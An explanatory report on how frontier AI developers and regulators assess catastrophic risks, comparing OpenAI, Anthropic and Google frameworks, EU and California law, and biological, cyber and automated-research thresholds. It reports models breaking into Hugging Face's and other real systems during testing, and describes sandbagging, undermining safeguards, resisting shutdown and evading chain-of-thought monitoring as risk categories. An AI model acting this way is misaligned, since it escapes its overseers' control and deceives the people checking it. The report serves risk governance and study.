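# Frontier AI risk assessment: how developers identify, test and track risks from multimodal and personalised models

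## What frontier risk assessment is

Frontier AI risk assessment is how developers of the most capable AI models find out whether a model could contribute to very large harms, and decide what to do if it could. These harms include biological and chemical weapons, large cyberattacks, and AI systems that escape their developers' control. Companies at first published their procedures voluntarily, but California and the European Union now require the largest developers to have them.

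A frontier model is a general-purpose model at or near the most capable level of its time. Someone who asks a leading chatbot to plan a kitchen renovation and then fix the budget spreadsheet is probably using one. Developers' definitions can be narrower. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) defines a frontier model as one whose reasoning and ability to act over many steps come near or exceed those of other Google models. Google also counts successive versions as one model if their basic abilities come mainly from the same training run, though it may test the later versions again.

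A multimodal model takes in or produces more than one kind of data, such as text, images, sound and video. For example, a tenant can photograph the error code on a boiler, ask aloud what it means, and hear a spoken answer. A personalised model's answers depend on stored facts about the user, past conversations, connected accounts or a chosen personality. An assistant that stored a user's nut allergy in March, for instance, can leave almonds out of a recipe in June. A product can be both multimodal and personalised. Both features make testing harder, because a tester who types questions into a new conversation learns little about how the model handles a voice or a photograph, or how it uses personal information a user has shared over six months.

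### The assessment cycle

Developers divide the work differently and use different names for the parts, but it comes down to eight steps.

1. Choose the risks that are severe enough to follow.
2. Describe the threats: who or what could cause each harm, by which steps, and what the model would have to contribute.
3. Set thresholds, the levels of ability at which stronger protection becomes necessary.
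4. Test how close the model comes to them.
5. Add safeguards.
6. Decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable, and release the model, restrict it or hold it back.
7. Monitor the model in use.
8. Revise the risks, thresholds and tests as the evidence changes.

Google's procedure illustrates how the middle steps fit together. Before the first outside release of a new frontier model, Google tests it for the specific threats it has described. It also sets "alert thresholds" slightly below the real ones, so that a model is less likely to cross a real threshold unnoticed between tests. When a model reaches an alert threshold, Google assesses how close it is to the real one and draws up a response plan, which usually means adding safeguards. If a model reaches the real threshold, staff estimate how much risk remains with the safeguards in place, and an internal governance body decides whether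 that risk is acceptable. Google can revisit the estimate later if the model's use provides new evidence.

In practice, these steps don't always happen in the numbered order. On August 7, 2026, OpenAI concluded that Astra, a model it had not yet released, might have reached its highest threshold for cyberattack ability. This followed a July security incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI reported in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on August 18, that it had stopped one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks while it strengthened its research environments, and that it would revise its framework. It did not state that Astra met the threshold until September 1, in *Path to Astra*. So OpenAI was adding safeguards and planning revisions before it had settled what its tests meant. That order seems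 right when the model being tested might be able to attack the computers it runs on.

The cycle can also run several times for one model. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) sets out three stages: research, use by the company's own staff, and release to outsiders. A model needs a safety review to move from one stage to the next.

### Capability, propensity, safeguard and residual risk

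A coding assistant with access to a company's servers can illustrate four terms used throughout risk assessment: capability, propensity, safeguard and residual risk. Capability is what the assistant can do. If a tester can, with enough effort, get it to find an unknown flaw in a server and write a program that exploits it, the assistant has that capability, even if no customer ever sees it. Propensity is what the assistant tends to do. When a locked server blocks a routine task, the assistant may report the obstacle or break in, and how often it does each is separate from how good it is at breaking in. A safeguard is any measure that lowers the risk, such as training the model to refuse harmful requests, cutting its internet connection, or checking who holds an account. Residual risk is the chance that something still goes wrong with the safeguards in place, combined with the damage that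 would follow.

The distinction matters because a developer can argue for safety from any of the first three, and each argument needs its own evidence. The simplest argument is that the model lacks dangerous capabilities. Google treats a model that reaches none of its thresholds as acceptable because the model should lack the abilities to contribute substantially to the harms in question. Once a model reaches a threshold, Google can no longer use that argument. For misuse, in which a person intends the harm, it then relies on safeguards. For the risk that a model itself undermines human control, Google also allows developers to argue, at its lower threshold, that the model is very unlikely to have the propensities the harm would require.

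None of these is easy to measure. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* treats the results of a single round of capability testing as a lower bound, since better tools and techniques may later bring out more than the testers found. OpenAI has also treated models as having crossed a threshold when it could not rule this out, even without direct evidence that they had. Residual risk is even harder to measure objectively, and Google says that its assessments will often involve some subjective analysis.

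Google also considers competitors' models. If another company's public model is just as capable and has weaker safeguards, releasing Google's model adds little risk, because an attacker can already use the other one. This reasoning is sound for a single release but less satisfactory as a general rule, since it lets the least careful developer lower the standard for the rest.

### The documents

A safety framework is a developer's published account of which severe risks it assesses, how it assesses them, and what it does in response to the results. OpenAI has two, including its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which sets out how the company decides which dangerous abilities to track and what protection each level of ability requires. Version 2, dated April 15, 2025, appears to be the current text. OpenAI applied the framework to Astra in September 2026, and its list of safety posts from October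 7 to November 9 contains no new edition. However, OpenAI's November account describes a new process, safety cases, so version 2 alone is an outdated basis for judging the company. Safety cases are structured arguments, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a given use.

OpenAI published the second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, on May 28, 2026, to explain how it meets its legal duties. It covers harmful manipulation and loss of control as well as weapons and cyberattacks. In the announcement, OpenAI (2026) calls the Preparedness Framework "the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks, including practices that go further than the law requires.

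Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is voluntary, and version 3.4 took effect on July 8, 2026. It separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors from what Anthropic thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic does not promise to follow the industry-wide recommendations on its own because, it argues, if one careful company paused while others continued, the least careful would set the pace. It also commits to publishing Risk Reports, which consider a model's abilities, the threats and the safeguards together.

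Google's framework, often credited to its laboratory Google DeepMind, reached version 3.1 on April 17, 2026. It has one threshold level for severe harm and a newer, lower one for harm that is "significant" but not severe.

Other developers publish frameworks too. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey by the research organisation METR, traces the practice back to September 2023. Sixteen companies promised to write such policies at an AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, and four more joined later. By December 2025, METR counted twelve that had published one: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic, Naver, Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and NVIDIA. All twelve describe safeguards for release, but only nine set capability thresholds, and only seven commit to bringing out a model's full abilities in testing. Cohere's policy deals with risks such as insecure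 code and illegal discrimination, which are very different from mass-casualty weapons. Several companies have rewritten their policies since METR's count, so these totals are only a guide to how much the policies vary.

### What counts as severe

These documents concern severe or catastrophic harm, and their publishers mean different things by it.

| Document | Harm that meets the description |
|---|---|
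| OpenAI, *Preparedness Framework* | Thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic losses in the hundreds of billions of dollars |
| OpenAI, *Frontier Governance Framework* | Includes more than 50 deaths, or $1 billion of property damage or losses, from a single incident to which a model materially contributes |
| Anthropic, *Responsible Scaling Policy* | The most severe potential harms, such as existential threats or the fundamental destabilisation of global systems |
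| Google, *Frontier Safety Framework* | No figure |

Suppose a small group uses a model's help to release a toxic gas in a railway station, killing 200 people and causing slight property damage. If the model's help was material, this is a severe harm under the Frontier Governance Framework, with four times the deaths needed to qualify. Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, it is severe only if the gas also gravely injured thousands of people, since OpenAI counts grave injuries as well as deaths. The attack falls outside Anthropic's description because it comes nowhere near destabilising global systems. Under Google's framework, it could be judged either severe or significant, which is a lower level of harm.

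The definitions sort possible risks in advance by how bad a threat could plausibly become, so neither OpenAI's Preparedness team nor Anthropic could ignore such an attack. A model that helps amateurs make a chemical weapon might contribute to two hundred deaths or to several thousand, and both companies set thresholds for that ability. The definitions differ over threats whose worst plausible outcome is a few hundred deaths, which fall within OpenAI's legal framework but outside its Preparedness Framework. OpenAI says the high bar helps give the gravest risks the attention they need, and that its other safety work covers many lesser harms. Anthropic likewise leaves lesser harms to its usage rules and other research.

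OpenAI's thresholds for biological and chemical weapons have barely changed, even though the death toll they are meant to address has dropped from "thousands" to "more than 50". The upper two tiers in the Frontier Governance Framework repeat the two thresholds of the Preparedness Framework almost word for word, so OpenAI uses the same test of ability for both death tolls. Either the thresholds are low enough to catch the smaller attacks too, or OpenAI has not yet updated them to reflect the legal definition.

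If the two hundred deaths instead came one at a time over a year, among isolated people whose companion chatbot remembered their worst thoughts and repeated them back, the figure of 50 would not apply, because there would be no single incident. OpenAI's wording could still cover these deaths, because it gives its figures as cases that the definition includes, not as the whole definition. But a definition built around one disastrous event fits a weapon much better than a product that does a little harm to each of a great many users, which seems the most likely form of harm from personalised models.

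### The laws

The EU AI Act applies to companies that offer general-purpose models with "systemic risk" in the European Union, wherever the company is based. It presumes that a model poses such risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, or basic arithmetic steps. The duties began on August 2, 2025, with two more years for models already on the market. The Act as passed let the European Commission fine providers from August 2, 2026. Developers can show that they comply by signing the Act's Code of Practice. According to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, signatories must define measurable risk tiers for each systemic risk, including at least one tier that the model has not reached.

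California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier AI Act, has been in force since January 1, 2026. It requires a "large frontier developer" to write a framework, publish it on its website and comply with it. A large frontier developer is a company that has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027 and puts a similar duty on large frontier developers.

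Developers must comply with the document they designate as their legal framework, so the choice of document matters. OpenAI has designated its Frontier Governance Framework for both California and the EU, and in it commits not to deploy a model whose residual risk is too high. In its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI makes a stronger promise to halt further development of a model that reaches a Critical threshold until it has specified adequate safeguards. The Frontier Governance Framework has no such clause, so OpenAI does not appear to be legally bound by that promise. Anthropic similarly uses its own definition of catastrophic risk in its Responsible Scaling Policy and addresses SB 53's definition in separate compliance documents.

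## Deciding which risks to track

Before a developer can test for a risk, someone has to suggest it and the developer has to agree to track it. Tracking a risk commits the developer to a good deal of work, from describing the threat to preparing safeguards, so developers keep their lists of tracked risks short. A risk left off the list doesn't automatically get any of this work.

### Where candidates come from

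Developers identify most candidate risks through their own staff and the specialists they consult. Google draws on its internal catalogues of risks, its employees' expertise and outside research. OpenAI combines its own research with advice from academics, independent experts, the US government and industry bodies such as the Frontier Model Forum. Outside experts matter most where the developer can't judge a threat by itself. For example, a virologist may know which laboratory step most beginners fail at, and so whether a chatbot's advice on that step would make a difference.

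Incidents are stronger evidence of risk than predictions, but developers get that evidence only after something has gone wrong. OpenAI considers its experience with released models an important source of information about existing risks, but says that new kinds of severe harm may require strong safeguards before anyone has been harmed.

Some candidate risks come from laws and official codes. The main source in Europe is the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the part of the EU Code of Practice that deals with systemic risks. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework defines its cyberattack and weapons categories in almost the same words as the Code, but it defines harmful manipulation differently. The Code includes "personalised targeting" and influence that builds up over many turns of a conversation, while OpenAI names influence operations, election interference and other coordinated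 campaigns. OpenAI's wording doesn't exclude a chatbot that uses its memory of people's private lives to sway them individually, but a reader would not think of that case from the examples.

### OpenAI's five criteria

OpenAI publishes the test that a candidate has to pass, which it based partly on Meta's framework. An ability becomes a Tracked Category, with established tests and thresholds, if the risk it creates meets five criteria:

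1. **Plausible.** OpenAI can identify a chain of causes by which frontier AI would lead to severe harm.
2. **Measurable.** OpenAI can build or adopt tests whose results closely follow the potential for that harm.
3. **Severe.** At least one believable threat would reach OpenAI's bar for severe harm, such as thousands of deaths.
4. **Net new.** The same people could not already cause the same harm, at the same scale and cost, with the tools of about 2021 and no frontier AI.
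5. **Instantaneous or irremediable.** People feel the harm at once, or it is bound to follow because nobody has a feasible way to put things right.

In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), which announced the current version, OpenAI says the criteria pick out risks it needs to prepare for in advance. This explains the fifth criterion, because a company has some chance to notice and respond to a harm that develops slowly and can be reversed, but it gets no second chance after a pathogen is released.

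The fourth criterion depends on a fixed baseline for comparison. Without one, a developer could compare each model with the last, find only a small difference every time, and miss how much the models had changed overall. Other developers use different baselines. Anthropic uses the best AI models of 2023 for its threshold on novel biological and chemical weapons, and Google compares misuse risks with a world that has no generative AI.

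Three areas are Tracked Categories: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement, which means AI speeding up AI research. OpenAI puts other potentially severe risks into Research Categories. Some of these need more study before OpenAI can measure them rigorously. Others would do no direct harm but could weaken the safeguards against the tracked risks. There are five:

- **Long-range autonomy:** carrying out a long series of actions, such as a cyberattack, without human direction.
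- **Sandbagging:** performing differently in safety tests than in real use, for instance by hiding an ability.
- **Autonomous replication and adaptation:** surviving, copying itself, resisting shutdown and acquiring resources.
- **Undermining safeguards:** deceiving the people or systems that oversee the model, or sabotaging the protections around it.
- **Nuclear and radiological:** helping someone create such a threat.

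OpenAI promises to develop threat models and tests for its Research Categories and to publish summaries of its findings where feasible. These categories have no High or Critical thresholds that would automatically require stronger safeguards, but they can still affect a release. For long-range autonomy, for example, OpenAI plans to require a report on the safeguards against a model acting harmfully on its own if that model reaches a threshold in a Tracked Category.

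### Nuclear and radiological weapons

OpenAI moved nuclear weapons from its tracked list to its research list in April 2025, even though they easily meet its bar for severity. It gives two main reasons. Anyone building a working weapon would need classified expertise, as well as fissile material and specialised equipment that are very hard to get. And no company can fully study the risk by itself, because so much of the subject is classified. OpenAI doesn't say which criterion nuclear weapons fail, but the first reason bears on whether the threat is plausible and the second on whether OpenAI can measure it.

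These reasons apply less to radiological weapons. A "dirty bomb" uses ordinary explosives to scatter radioactive material, which could come from a hospital or a factory, so its maker needs no fissile material. OpenAI accepts that nuclear and radiological risks are distinct, but it prioritises nuclear research because it expects nuclear harm to be much more severe. In the meantime, it builds safeguards to stop its models from assisting with dangerous weapons questions, and tests how well the models refuse them.

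Developers can sometimes assess a risk even when the relevant information is classified. The European Commission's examples of suitable tests include "proxy evaluations for classified materials", which use unclassified tasks in place of the secret ones. OpenAI plans to consult US national security officials.

A category's name can also cover more than the developer tests. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework includes nuclear and radiological weapons in its "CBRN" (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear) category, but the category's upper two tiers describe only biological and chemical threats. Chemical weapons also get less attention than biological ones, since OpenAI prioritises biological tests and uses the results as indicators for the biological and chemical category as a whole.

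### How Google and the EU choose

Google's procedure is looser. It identifies risks that its models could create, analyses their characteristics, and decides which could be significant or severe. It has identified four risk areas so far: CBRN, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and a combined area for automated AI research and misalignment (a model acting against its developers' intentions). Google then writes specific scenarios and thresholds for each.

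Google has not published criteria that a risk must meet, so it has more freedom than OpenAI in choosing which risks to track. For example, it acknowledges that manipulation causes harm more slowly than some other threats, which would count against tracking it under OpenAI's fifth criterion. Google still tracks manipulation, and uses the slower pace only to argue against very costly security for the model. However, outsiders have no rule for checking Google's choices and can't tell which risks it considered and rejected.

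The EU procedure has more steps. Under the Code, as the European Commission sets it out, a provider must:

1. List the risks that its model might pose to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must use incidents and near misses, evidence from similar models, and information from official bodies such as the EU's AI Office.
2. Analyse the nature and sources of each risk.
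3. Decide which ones are systemic.
4. Add four specified risks regardless of the result: CBRN weapons, loss of control, cyber offence and harmful manipulation.
5. Write scenarios for every risk on the final list.

Besides weapons and hacking, the examples that providers must draw on in the first step include public mental health, privacy, child sexual abuse material and non-consensual intimate images. The Code also lists a model's ability to process several kinds of data, its ability to persuade, and its number of users as possible sources of risk. A company that adds voice to a popular companion chatbot would have to consider all three.

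But the provider decides which candidates are systemic. A systemic risk has to be specific to the abilities of the most advanced models, have a significant effect on the EU market, and be able to spread widely through the businesses and people who use the model. A provider might reasonably conclude that fake sexual images fail the first condition, because much weaker models can make them too. The chairs who led the drafting of the chapter favour this narrow reading, and asked the Commission to state that the duties cover only risks specific to the most advanced models.

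Under the Code, speed and irreversibility are reasons to track a risk, but neither is essential. A risk doesn't have to be easy to measure either. If measurable tiers don't suit a risk, the provider can set another standard for what is acceptable, unless the risk is one of the four the Code specifies. Harmful manipulation is one of those four, so it needs measurable tiers, but OpenAI calls its work on the subject exploratory and its public framework contains no such tiers. The public framework is a summary of a document that OpenAI prepares for the EU, which may include them.

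### The current lists

The table uses the April 2025 categories of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. OpenAI is rewriting the framework but still applied its levels on November 5, when it rated its new GPT-6 Cyber model "Critical" (CNA, *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*).

| Document | Main categories | Exploratory or under study |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, *Preparedness Framework*, version 2 | Biological and chemical; cybersecurity; AI self-improvement | Long-range autonomy; sandbagging; autonomous replication and adaptation; undermining safeguards; nuclear and radiological |
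| OpenAI, *Frontier Governance Framework* | Cyber offence; CBRN; loss of control through self-improvement | Harmful manipulation; other forms of loss of control |
| Anthropic, *Responsible Scaling Policy*, version 3.4 | Known types of chemical and biological weapons; novel ones; misaligned AI in high-stakes settings; automated research | Automated research in fields other than AI |
| Google, *Frontier Safety Framework*, version 3.1 | CBRN; cyber; automated AI research and misalignment | Harmful manipulation |
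| EU Code of Practice | CBRN; loss of control; cyber offence; harmful manipulation | Any other systemic risk that the provider identifies |

Every developer lists biological weapons and some form of AI that speeds up AI research or escapes control. All except Anthropic also list cyberattacks, for which Anthropic has no separate threshold. This gap is surprising because cyberattack ability led OpenAI to pause work on Astra in August. Manipulation is the least firmly established risk on these lists. OpenAI removed persuasion from its Preparedness Framework in 2025 and now covers manipulation only in the document it wrote for regulators.

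### Three candidates

OpenAI classes help with biological weapons as a tracked risk. Its framework doesn't classify non-consensual sexual images or emotional reliance (depending on a model for emotional support in a way that damages the user's life), so we apply OpenAI's wording to them in the last two columns below.

| Criterion | Biological weapons help | Non-consensual sexual images | Emotional reliance |
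|---|---|---|---|
| Plausible | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Measurable | Pass | Pass | Doubtful |
| Severe | Pass | Fail | Arguable |
| Net new | Pass | Arguable | Probably passes |
| Instantaneous or irremediable | Pass | Pass | Fail |

OpenAI may have had help with biological weapons in mind when it wrote the criteria. A model could talk a beginner through problems that would otherwise end the project. The resulting weapon could kill thousands, and once a contagious agent starts to spread, no one can reliably stop it. OpenAI can test for this risk by dividing the work into five stages, from the first idea to the release of the agent, and checking how much the model helps with each. Someone with only basic training and the tools of 2021 would have struggled to complete all five.

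**Non-consensual sexual images** would not clearly meet OpenAI's bar for severity, even with thousands of victims, unless OpenAI counts psychological damage as grave injury. If a student uses an image model to undress a classmate in a photograph and sends the result round the school, the harm is immediate, and the victim can never be sure that every copy is gone. Testers can check fairly directly whether a model will make such a picture. Whether the harm is net new depends on the comparison. A skilled person could fake these images in 2021, but a teenager with no skill could not have made dozens in an evening. OpenAI leaves harms below the bar to its other safety work. Under the EU Code, a provider must at least consider these images when it compiles its list of risks.

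**Emotional reliance** is a harder case. It could plausibly meet the severity criterion because so many people use chatbots. If a chatbot had 500 million users and one in 100,000 came to grave harm through dependence on it, 5,000 people would be harmed. It is less clear that the risk can be measured, because testers can count how often a model encourages dependence but can't easily predict how months of such encouragement will affect a particular person. The risk is also not clearly new, since people became attached to simpler chatbots before 2021, though those were much less convincing companions. It most clearly fails the fifth criterion, because the harm usually builds up gradually and the company can change the model. OpenAI says it studies its models' "relational capabilities", including their effects on emotional wellbeing, outside the Preparedness Framework. EU providers have to consider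 the risk under public mental health.

### Problems with the criteria

The requirement that a risk be measurable is practical, because a threshold is useless if no one can tell when a model has crossed it. But it also means that a risk can stay off the main list because nobody has worked out how to test for it, and researchers are less likely to develop tests for a risk that isn't on the list. OpenAI's Research Categories are a sensible way to address this, as long as the company funds the research and moves risks to the main list when the research succeeds. Ease of measurement also influences developers even without a formal rule. Anthropic is worried about automated research in energy, robotics and weapons development as well as AI, but for now it evaluates only AI research, partly because that is easier to assess.

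In July 2026, an unreleased OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face's systems during testing. This looks much like the long-range autonomy that OpenAI had placed in a Research Category fifteen months earlier. OpenAI had warned that a model with this ability and strong hacking skills might get past its containment, but it had no threshold for autonomy that would have required stronger protection in advance.

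The fifth criterion is harder to defend in its present form. It makes sense to prepare first for harms that leave no time to react, but slower harms are not necessarily easy to correct. A harm spread thinly over millions of private conversations may go unnoticed for years because each user sees only their own, and a company may be reluctant to remove a feature that people depend on.

OpenAI also sometimes applies the criterion flexibly, as it does with AI self-improvement, which is hardly instantaneous. One of its definitions of the Critical level involves faster progress sustained over several months, and the harm would come indirectly, as new dangers appeared faster than people could manage them. OpenAI tracks this risk because the result is "potentially irremediable". That seems fair, but by the same reasoning a gradual loss of the public's ability to tell real recordings from fake ones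 could qualify, if it became bad enough and nobody knew how to reverse it.

Developers reply that a short list keeps attention on the worst dangers and that they have other policies for the rest. Anthropic says it would rather keep its policy focused on the catastrophic risks it considers most important than expand it to cover every obligation. The argument about attention is convincing, because a team that had to write thresholds for fifty risks would probably write bad ones, and biological weapons deserve more of its time than chatbot rudeness.

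The second half depends on how strong the other policies are. When OpenAI took persuasion off the list, for example, it explained that it handles political persuasion by restricting the use of its tools for campaigning and lobbying, giving its models rules of behaviour, and investigating misuse. These are real protections, but they mostly work by forbidding or catching abuse. Under the Preparedness Framework, by contrast, a model that reaches a High threshold can't be released until OpenAI judges that its safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk. Anyone assessing a claim that another policy covers a missing risk should ask who makes the decision under that policy and what test result would stop a release.

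### Searching for risks nobody has listed

All these procedures work best on risks that someone has already thought of. Finding the others takes open-ended testing, in which testers explore a model without a particular harm in mind. The European Commission requires some of this testing to look for unexpected behaviour or abilities, but only as part of studying each risk that a provider has already identified. A tester examining cyberattacks might discover a surprising new way for the model to attack a network, but the rule doesn't require anyone to look for dangers outside the provider's list. To find those, providers have to rely on the first step of the identification process and on what they learn once the model is in use. The Code's suggested methods include interviews and surveys about how models affect people, including vulnerable groups. These seem more likely than any laboratory test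 to reveal emotional harms.

Developers have published much less about how they look for new risks than about the risks they have chosen to track. Google says it continues to look for new areas of severe risk, but its framework names only the four it has accepted. OpenAI is more open, explaining why persuasion did not meet its criteria for tracking and which risks it is still studying. Neither framework reports a new risk category found by testing a model without a particular harm in mind.

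Some of the most useful recent findings came from accidents. After OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach, Anthropic reported evidence that its models had also broken into real systems during evaluations, according to the Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. Both companies already knew that models might attack computers, but they had paid less attention to the possibility that the tests themselves would give a model the opportunity.

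## Turning a risk into a threat model and a threshold

Developers describe each threat in a threat model and base the threshold on what the AI model would have to contribute to it. A category such as "cyberattacks" is too broad to test on its own. Almost any chatbot can explain what a computer virus is, for example, and nobody would hold one back for that.

### From a named risk to a testable line

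*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) divides a risk area into scenarios by actor, target and means of attack. The paper comes from SaferAI, an organisation that studies AI risk management. The steps below apply this approach to an invented case of ransomware, in which criminals lock a victim's files and demand payment.

1. **Actor:** a gang of four people with ordinary computing skills and little money.
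2. **Goal:** a ransom from a regional hospital.
3. **Pathway:** get into the network, take over an administrator's account, spread to the important machines unnoticed, lock the files, and collect the payment.
4. **Bottleneck:** spreading unnoticed. The gang can buy stolen passwords and ready-made locking software, but none of its members can do this step.
5. **What the model must contribute:** the work of the missing specialist.
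6. **Threshold:** the model can take over a realistic copy of a hospital's network, with normal defences, without expert help.

The bottleneck matters most because the chances of success at each step multiply. Suppose the gang has a 90% chance at each of the four easy steps and a 5% chance at the hard one, which gives it an overall chance of about 3%. A model that made all four easy steps certain would raise this only to 5%, while a model that raised the hard step to 50% would raise it to 33%. A tester who measured only how much a model helps with the easy steps would therefore learn very little about the danger.

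Researchers find bottlenecks in different ways. Murray and colleagues describe work by Rodriguez and others, who treat any step that takes at least 10% of an attack's total resources as a bottleneck, then measure how much AI reduces the resources that step needs. Murray and colleagues prefer to estimate the likelihood of each step, which they think may suit more kinds of risk.

The bottleneck can also depend on the kind of model the attacker has. A beginner whose experiment has failed may not know which details to type into a chatbot, but could easily photograph the result. A threat model written for text-only models may therefore treat a step as a barrier that a multimodal model would remove.

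Google uses similar reasoning to set its Critical Capability Levels (CCLs), the thresholds for severe harm. It identifies the main foreseeable paths to that harm and defines each CCL as the "minimal set of capabilities" a model needs to cause the harm. For the ransomware gang, the set would include spreading through a network but not writing a convincing email, which the gang can do by itself. A model that lacks any part of the set can't complete the path. This supports Google's view that a model below every threshold is acceptable, but only for the paths Google has foreseen.

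The published CCLs for misuse describe the effect on the world, such as additional harm from weapons. They don't list these capabilities, so outsiders can't see which ones Google considers essential.

### Biological and chemical weapons

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets two thresholds for each Tracked Category. "High" covers abilities that significantly increase existing routes to severe harm, and "Critical" covers those that could create a kind of threat with no ready precedent. The Frontier Governance Framework has three tiers. Tier 1 describes weaker models, and Tiers 2 and 3 largely repeat High and Critical.

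Anthropic also has two thresholds for these weapons, CB-1 and CB-2. Google has a CCL and a Tracked Capability Level (TCL), its lower type of threshold for significant harm. Google's two levels also cover radiological and nuclear weapons.

| Threshold | Who gets the help | What the model contributes |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Tier 1 | Anyone | Little advantage over search engines and public information, or minor help to experts |
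| OpenAI, High and Tier 2 | "Novices" with a basic relevant technical background | Meaningful help, beyond what the tools of 2021 offered, that enables them to create known threats |
| OpenAI, Critical and Tier 3 | An expert, or no one | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat; or, connected to equipment, completes the full engineering or synthesis cycle of a regulated or new biological threat without human intervention |
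| Anthropic, CB-1 (non-novel weapons) | People with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree | Significant help in making or obtaining, and then deploying, weapons with serious potential for catastrophic damage |
| Anthropic, CB-2 (novel weapons) | A well-resourced team | Replaces the world-leading specialist whom the team would otherwise have to recruit, from design to deployment |
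| Google, TCL | Actors with low to medium resources | Help that creates a material risk of attacks causing significant but not severe harm |
| Google, CCL | Actors with low to medium resources | Help that results in additional expected harm "at severe scale" |

OpenAI and Anthropic set fairly similar thresholds for models that help beginners, but Anthropic's wording includes deploying the weapon, while OpenAI's High threshold mentions only creating it. A model that could help a student make a toxin but not deploy it might therefore meet OpenAI's threshold and not Anthropic's.

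The upper thresholds differ more. OpenAI's first test for Critical is whether the model can help an expert do more than they otherwise could, while Anthropic's is whether it can make up for the lack of such an expert on a team. Helping a specialist is probably easier than replacing one, so a model could reach OpenAI's threshold first. Anthropic also specifies the team (millions of dollars and recent PhDs from leading programmes) and the harm (at least comparable to COVID-19). These details help testers decide whom to recruit for a study and what task to give them.

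Google's TCL and CCL are hard to tell apart. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* (2026), a review by a team member at the research organisation GovAI, points out that the only difference is between the words "significant" and "severe", and that Google doesn't explain how they differ in practice. The CCL's phrase "expected harm" is also ambiguous. A 1% chance of 10,000 deaths is an expected harm of 100 deaths, and it is unclear whether Google would judge the severity by the 100 or the 10,000.

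### Cyberattacks

| Threshold | What the model can do |
|---|---|
| OpenAI, Tier 1 | Gives help equivalent to public resources, or material technical help to active operations that use known methods |
| OpenAI, High and Tier 2 | Removes bottlenecks to larger cyber operations, for example by automating whole operations against "reasonably hardened" targets, or the discovery and exploitation of useful vulnerabilities |
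| OpenAI, Critical and Tier 3 | With tools, finds unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened, critical real-world systems and builds working exploits without human intervention; or plans and carries out new kinds of attack on hardened targets from a high-level goal alone |
| Google, CCL | Gives enough help with high-impact attacks to cause additional expected harm "at severe scale" |

At the High level, OpenAI is mainly worried that automation will multiply existing attacks and upset the balance between attackers and defenders. The ransomware gang belongs at this level. At the Critical level, one person might be able to cause a catastrophe by hacking military systems, industrial systems or OpenAI's own systems.

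A tester could turn most of OpenAI's wording into a test by setting up a network with ordinary defences and seeing whether the model can take it over, but words such as "many" and "reasonably" are open to interpretation. Google's wording also requires an estimate of how much harm the ability would cause.

A model can give "material technical assistance" to a live attack and still be in Tier 1, OpenAI's lowest tier, as long as the methods are known.

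### Automated AI research

| Threshold | What the model can do, or has done |
|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | Has the same effect as giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024 |
| OpenAI, Critical | Fully automates AI research, as shown by a superhuman research agent, or by a generation's improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months |
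| Google, acceleration CCL | Has helped to accelerate AI progress substantially from historical rates |
| Google, automation CCL | Can fully automate the work of any Google team that improves AI capabilities, at roughly the same total cost |
| Anthropic, automated research | Can replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost; or AI progress doubles in speed, plausibly in large part because of automated research |

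In Anthropic's sense, doubling the rate of progress means making two years' progress in one. Anthropic gives the example of a year in which developers use three times as much computing power and their algorithms become three times as efficient, which together make the "effective" scale 3 × 3 = 9 times as large. At double that rate, the effective scale would become 9 × 9 = 81 times as large in a year, because the second year's growth multiplies the first's. Simply doubling 9 to 18 would amount to only about 1.3 years' progress at the old rate.

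Doubling researchers' productivity would less than double overall AI progress, because researchers are only one of the inputs. Suppose that AI tools made every researcher twice as productive, and that this doubled the rate of algorithmic progress from a threefold gain each year to a ninefold one. If computing power still grew threefold, the combined gain would be 27-fold, or a year and a half's progress at the earlier rate of ninefold a year. The actual gain may be smaller, since researchers need computing power to test their ideas and may use up the easiest ones first. A company could therefore truthfully report that AI had doubled its researchers' output and still be well short of Anthropic's threshold.

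Anthropic's second test requires progress to be twice as fast as both the rate Anthropic would otherwise expect and the fastest rate it has seen over at least three generations of models without much help from AI. The trend must also look likely to produce further acceleration. Since it was reworded in July 2026, the test has excluded cases in which AI only keeps progress steady while other sources of progress slow down. A company could therefore depend heavily on AI for its research without meeting this test, although it might still meet the one about replacing staff.

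OpenAI's speed test for Critical requires progress at five times the 2024 rate, so judged on speed alone, a developer would probably reach Anthropic's threshold first. Google gives no figure for a substantial acceleration. It lets its assessors use evidence of its own research progress, because it doesn't expect outsiders to put much more effort than Google into using its models for AI research.

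With these measures of speed, a developer can confirm that research has accelerated only afterwards, when the model has already been in use. The tests of what a model can do, such as whether it can replace a research team, could give earlier warning.

### Loss of control

The Frontier Governance Framework treats automated research as one part of a wider risk, in which people can no longer direct, correct or shut down a model. OpenAI describes three tiers:

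- **Tier 1:** the model reliably completes complex tasks but falls short of human experts, and deceives people only in narrow situations where the prompt strongly pushes it to.
- **Tier 2:** it roughly matches an expert on long, complex tasks and can reliably evade several kinds of testing, including monitoring of its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering.
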